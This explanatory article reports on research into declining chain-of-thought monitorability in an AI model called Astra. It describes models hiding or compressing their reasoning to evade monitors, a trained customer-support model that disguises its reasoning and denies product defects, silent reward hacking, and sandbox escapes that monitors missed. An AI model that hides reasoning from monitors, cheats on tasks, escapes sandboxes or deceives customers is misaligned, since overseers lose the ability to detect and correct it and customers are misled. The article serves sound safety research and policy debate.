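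A monitor could still follow Astra's derivation, because no step is missing. It would learn nothing from the passage about a desk and a mug that Astra wrote when told not to think about the question. But the question was which official had a particular nickname, and a model can recall that without working anything out. Neither example shows Astra hiding reasoning that it needed to write. Both count as successes on CoT-Control, so developers can't tell from a high score how much information a monitor would lose.

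OpenAI also ran Astra through the monitorability tests that Guan and colleagues had developed, without pushing it to hide anything. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with Sol for most lengths of reasoning, mainly because Astra wrote less. Its chains of thought often left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and more of them were empty or nearly so. At medium effort, where Astra wrote much less than Sol, it scored lower on almost every test.

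When OpenAI compared longer chains of thought of equal length, the gap in monitorability largely closed on several tests. A company may therefore recover some of the lost monitorability by paying for longer reasoning. But on some health questions that included a patient's opinion, Astra remained harder to monitor even at longer lengths. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning supported them on grounds that seemed independent of the opinion. Yet Astra's final answers acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did.

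Monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, but the reasons weren't always reassuring. In one test, both models leaked confidential figures, and Astra scored better because it hid them less well. Monitors that saw everything still generally did worse with Astra. When testers instructed the models to evade monitoring, Astra succeeded more often than Sol.

UK AISI also found that Astra compressed its reasoning more than earlier OpenAI models did and used more phrases with no clear meaning, though people could generally understand the reasoning. Preliminary evidence suggested that the reasoning might become less legible late in a long task, when a monitor of an autonomous agent would have to read it.

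### Competing explanations

One explanation is that better models simply need to write less. Companies judge a base model, meaning one that has finished only pretraining, partly by its perplexity. This measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits of uncertainty per token).

A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models built on lower-perplexity base models can do more without written reasoning. This makes sense if a better base model can do in one forward pass what an older one needed several written steps to do.

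OpenAI's November 2026 study of the model lifecycle supports this explanation. OpenAI examined how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to reason without a chain of thought and its ability to control one. Lower perplexity improved reasoning without a chain of thought. OpenAI calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but based on them it expects models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

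General capability only partly explains how much control a model has over its chain of thought. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more control than any other model available in October 2026, including the newer Astra. Nobody had noticed its high score because CoT-Control didn't exist when Google released the model. Cheng adds that even weaker Gemini models have more control than OpenAI's. If capability alone determined control, these older and weaker models should have scored lower than Astra, so differences in how the companies train their models probably matter too.

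Astra's recurrent depth is another possible cause, because running layers more than once lets a model do more before it writes a token. Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert*, the day before Astra's release, that the technique might make monitoring "difficult or impossible". OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture did not cause the rise in control. That claim doesn't cover how much Astra can do without writing, and the lifecycle study found that some architectural changes improve that ability. Recurrent depth could therefore help explain why Astra's chains of thought are short, even if it had no effect on how well Astra follows instructions about them.

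Models also learn about monitoring from their training documents. Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested this in March 2026, and *Monitorability Is Trainable* repeats their experiment. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-120B, acting as a customer-support agent, on invented documents that taught it to conceal product defects. They then trained it on documents that described a chain-of-thought monitor and a threat to shut the model down if the monitor found reasoning about concealment. The documents contained no examples of disguised reasoning, and no reward depended on the chain of thought.

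The model nevertheless began to disguise its reasoning. In the repeated experiment, it denied the defect in 55.6% of conversations about a defective product, and the monitor caught only 39.5% of those denials. So even a company that never grades reasoning could train a model on text that teaches it to hide its reasoning. But these researchers had first taught the model to deceive customers and then given it concentrated material about being caught. Ordinary web pages about monitoring may have a much weaker effect, and the experiment gives no estimate of their effect on Astra.

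Indirect pressure during training could also have contributed. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, but grading Astra's outputs could still have affected its reasoning, and so could training on text written by earlier models. The lifecycle study found that both reinforcement learning and model-generated data can increase control.

Reinforcement learning seems to have played a part, because Astra's control rose especially during that stage, whereas OpenAI had seen no such pattern in its previous models. The difference may be in what the training rewards. A model that learns only to solve maths problems gets no practice at following instructions about wording, while a general assistant gets a lot and may learn to follow them in its reasoning too.

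More than one of these explanations may be right. A stronger base model and looping could explain why Astra leaves out some of its reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training data could explain its control over the text it does write. OpenAI found that Astra's control and its ability to work without writing increased together, but this doesn't show whether one caused the other. To find out, the company could repeat part of Astra's training from the same starting point, changing one suspected cause each time.

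### What leaving reasoning ungraded preserves

Google has compared grading a model's reasoning with leaving it alone. Its safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which Cheng quotes, describes a small training run in which the reward system could see the model's thoughts. By the end, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions had risen by 26%, while words related to hacking appeared 61% less often in its reasoning. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

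In a comparable run where the reward system had no access to the model's reasoning, that reasoning kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that leaving reasoning ungraded prevents one way it can become less readable, though the runs were small and weren't part of training any released model.

Outcome training can make a chain of thought more trustworthy at first, as it did in the two large runs that OpenAI evaluated in 2025. It also did so in the small open model that lost most of its control during training.

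But leaving reasoning ungraded can't stop a stronger base model from solving a problem without writing anything. Astra's monitorability fell even though OpenAI believes it had avoided significant direct grading. The policy can therefore only delay the loss of readable reasoning on tasks that a model can do without writing out its reasoning, though it may preserve readability on other tasks for as long as they require long written reasoning. As models improve, they will be able to do more and more of those tasks without it.

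How fast this happens matters. Suppose the invoice agent can plan, without writing anything down, any cheat that a person could work out in three minutes. If the next version can do the same with 30-minute cheats, the company loses its view of both the decision to return stored totals and more elaborate schemes, such as changing the records its auditors use. UK AISI's figures for competition mathematics rose by about this much between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, but the institute warned that Astra's result might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

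### The wider decline in oversight

UK AISI had expected some of this. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, used interviews with 25 experts to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. Taylor personally thought oversight was "pretty decent" at the time, because people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did something bad. But Taylor worried that this was the easy period, and that more capable models would be better at subverting oversight and would do work that was harder for people to understand.

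By December the institute was more pessimistic. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated. The Chinese technology news service ifeng (凤凰网科技) gives some of their figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out its reasoning, Astra could solve problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, whereas no model the institute had tested before could solve problems longer than about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

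The institute also tested monitors that don't read reasoning. Researchers asked models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a model can access, while a monitor watched their actions. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, running without its safeguards, escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts. Earlier models did so in less than 15% of theirs. A newer model, which the institute identifies only by the code name DERWENT, escaped undetected in 32%.

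The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If refusals count as failures to escape, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. Even so, the result weakens the case for replacing chain-of-thought monitoring with action monitoring, as some sceptics propose. Both methods seem to work best against misbehaviour that takes many steps, and are getting worse at catching simple misbehaviour.

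### OpenAI's position and its critics

OpenAI defends releasing Astra on the grounds that it behaves better than its predecessor, even if it is harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol. The company treats alignment as its main protection against harm from misaligned models and monitoring as an extra layer. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) compares these trends to a seesaw, in which models may be becoming safer while people become less able to check them.

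Monitors will also flag a model less often if it reveals less. Astra's lower count is more convincing than it would be if monitors read only its reasoning, because its actions were easier to monitor than Sol's. But it is hard to tell how much of the drop comes from better behaviour and how much from revealing less without a measure of misbehaviour that doesn't depend on a monitor, like the one Baker and colleagues built for their coding tasks.

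OpenAI accepts that more declines of this size would soon make it much less confident that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It is investigating whether future training can reverse the rise in control, and it wants to develop other methods, such as monitoring activations or training models to confess. It also says it will not accept a decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. The system card gives no figure for that limit.

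*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* doubts that this plan will work. It argues that OpenAI is relying on a method the company knows will probably not last, and that no promising replacement exists yet. It predicts that chain-of-thought monitoring will probably never again be as easy as it is now, and that within a year monitoring will very likely be unable to do what OpenAI needs it to do.

The criticism that there is no replacement is hard to answer, because a company can't know when it will have a new method that works. A firm limit would at least commit OpenAI to a decision before it has a finished model and customers waiting for it. Unless that limit is a number, outsiders can't tell whether the next decline has crossed it.

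### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Developers may not have to choose between leaving reasoning alone and rewarding reasoning that people like. *Monitorability Is Trainable* proposes rewarding a chain of thought for how much it reveals about what the model then does. The measure is conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z).

Here X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought, O is the output, and H is the uncertainty about the output, in bits. The formula gives the uncertainty left after reading the prompt, minus the uncertainty left after also reading the chain of thought.

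Suppose the invoice agent either repairs the function or hard-codes the totals, each half the time. Someone who has seen only the prompt has one bit of uncertainty about which it will do. If the agent always writes that it will look at the function carefully, its reasoning doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the mutual information is zero. If its reasoning always makes clear what it will do, no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is one bit. If readers can predict the output correctly 90% of the time, whether the reasoning points to a repair or to hard-coding, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

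To turn this into a reward, developers sample several attempts at the same prompt. They ask how much more probable each output is after its own reasoning than after a typical chain of thought from the group:

reward = [log₂ P(output | its own reasoning) − log₂ (average P(output | each sampled chain of thought))] ÷ length of the output.

Suppose one attempt plans a repair and carries it out, while another plans to hard-code the totals and does so. The model gives each output a probability of 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other attempt's. The average is 0.5, so each attempt earns log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.85, before division by length. If both attempts had contained the same bland reasoning, each output would have had a probability of 0.5 either way, and both attempts would have earned nothing.

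The attempt that hard-codes the totals receives the same reward as the honest one, so the agent has no reason to conceal a plan to cheat and some reason to write it down. The reward also requires no monitor, so the agent has none to learn to evade. Earlier work that rewarded models directly for being easy to monitor had produced limited and inconsistent gains.

A private code would earn the same reward as plain English. If the agent wrote "lantern" before hard-coding and "harbour" before repairing, its text would be perfectly informative to the model and useless to people. The method discourages this by limiting how far the outputs that follow a given chain of thought may drift from those of the original model. It measures the drift as

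χ² = Σ (new probability² ÷ original probability) − 1,

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. Suppose the original agent hard-coded the totals 10% of the time after writing that it would look for the bug. If training raises this to 20%, χ² is 0.11. If training raises it to 90%, χ² is 7.1, far above the limit of 0.4 used in the coding experiment. The limit makes it expensive to give old text a new meaning, but it can't remove a private shorthand that the model already had.

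Two further details make the method more cautious. First, the reward changes only the reasoning, while the limit on drift applies to the output. Second, the most informative quarter of attempts get no extra credit for being better than the rest, so training concentrates on the attempts that reveal least.

Anwar and colleagues introduced the mutual-information reward in February 2026, combining it with a monitor's score and a task reward to keep reasoning informative during reinforcement learning. In October, *Monitorability Is Trainable* used it alone, in a separate training stage meant to repair damage already done. After this stage, the small model that had learned to cheat silently on programming problems cheated in 26.6% of attempts, and its correct solutions rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. The monitor also detected cheating at a higher rate, so undetected cheating fell from about 85% of attempts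 to roughly 17%.

The same experiment shows why the limit on drift matters. Without it, the monitor caught more of the remaining cheats (54.5% instead of 37.4%), but it raised false alarms on 20.1% of the attempts that weren't cheating, up from 3.9% with the limit.

The customer-support model improved too. After the training, it denied defects in 24.5% of the relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and the monitor caught 93.1% of the remaining denials. Without the limit on drift, the denials stopped, which is a better result but a larger change in behaviour than developers might want from a method meant to improve the reasoning.

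The training can make a model reveal a plan it would have carried out anyway, or choose a different plan whose reasoning is already informative. The second effect explains why behaviour improved. In the programming experiment, most of the gain in correct solutions came from new reasoning that the original model would also have turned into correct code.

The method also helped with models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. On three sets of harmful requests, monitors became 3 to 11 percentage points more accurate at predicting whether a small model's response would be safe, averaging their accuracy on safe and unsafe responses. A probe that read the model's activations also improved. But the reasoning often became longer, roughly doubling on one set of moral judgements, so a company would need more computing to get the added information.

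This reward constrains content, but it also passes the rough check for a constraint on form, because the model can still express any thought. The method really constrains the relationship between the reasoning and the output.

Because of that focus on outputs, an agent gets no reward for writing that it wants more power if it then makes an ordinary repair, since the remark doesn't help predict the code. Training might gradually replace such remarks with text that does, even though they could be the only warning that a model has bad motives. Developers would have to check for this separately.

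It is also unclear how long the benefit would last. The training makes a model more inclined to write down what it is going to do, but doesn't make writing necessary, so a capable model with a strong reason to hide its plan might still leave it out. The experiments used models with faults the researchers had created, and the paper leaves open whether the gains would survive later training or pressure from a monitor. It did find that the training caused no meaningful increase in CoT controllability on science questions after allowing for length, which is some reassurance that the model had not simply learned to appear open.

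### Limits that companies could share

A company that keeps its models' reasoning readable may lose business to one that doesn't, so several researchers want shared limits. An obvious candidate is a limit on opaque serial depth, Sheffield and colleagues' measure of how much computation a model does between readable steps. This would stop a company from moving long reasoning into the network's internal states.

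A depth limit can miss gains in what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. By Pachocki's account, a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would have allowed Astra, despite its jump in this ability. Companies could instead agree to limit the ability itself, perhaps measured by the length of mathematics problem that a model solves half the time without writing. This would be closer to what a monitor needs to know, but companies would argue about the measurement, especially if a model might have been trained on the test problems.

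A limit on what models can do without writing would also be much harder to accept. A company can refuse to add loops and still improve its models in other ways. But if lower perplexity itself makes written reasoning less necessary, then to stay within the limit the company would have to improve its base models more slowly, which would leave them worse at nearly everything. draganover more modestly asks every leading company to publish how its base models' perplexity relates to what the finished models can do without a chain of thought, as OpenAI has done. If the relationship is steady, a company could predict soon after pretraining that a model will be less monitorable, before spending heavily on the later stages.

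The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already asks companies that sign it to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most capable models. The report should include information that bears on whether safeguards still work, such as a chain of thought becoming less legible to people. This could warn regulators about a change that affects the whole industry, but the code requires companies only to describe the loss, not to prevent or reverse it. The code's example also mentions only legibility, while Astra's monitorability was lower mostly because its reasoning was shorter and less informative.

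Lawyers have begun to argue for stronger duties. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter and O'Keefe, 2026) argues that advances in AI's capabilities must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise it. The article cites incidents in 2026 in which agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google broke into or misused other organisations' systems.

Pachocki has also called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. An agreement would be easier to keep if each company could verify that the others were complying, but verification would require companies to disclose details of architecture and training that they treat as trade secrets. An agreement that covered only some companies would also give the others an advantage, which would grow if reasoning without text turned out to be much more efficient.
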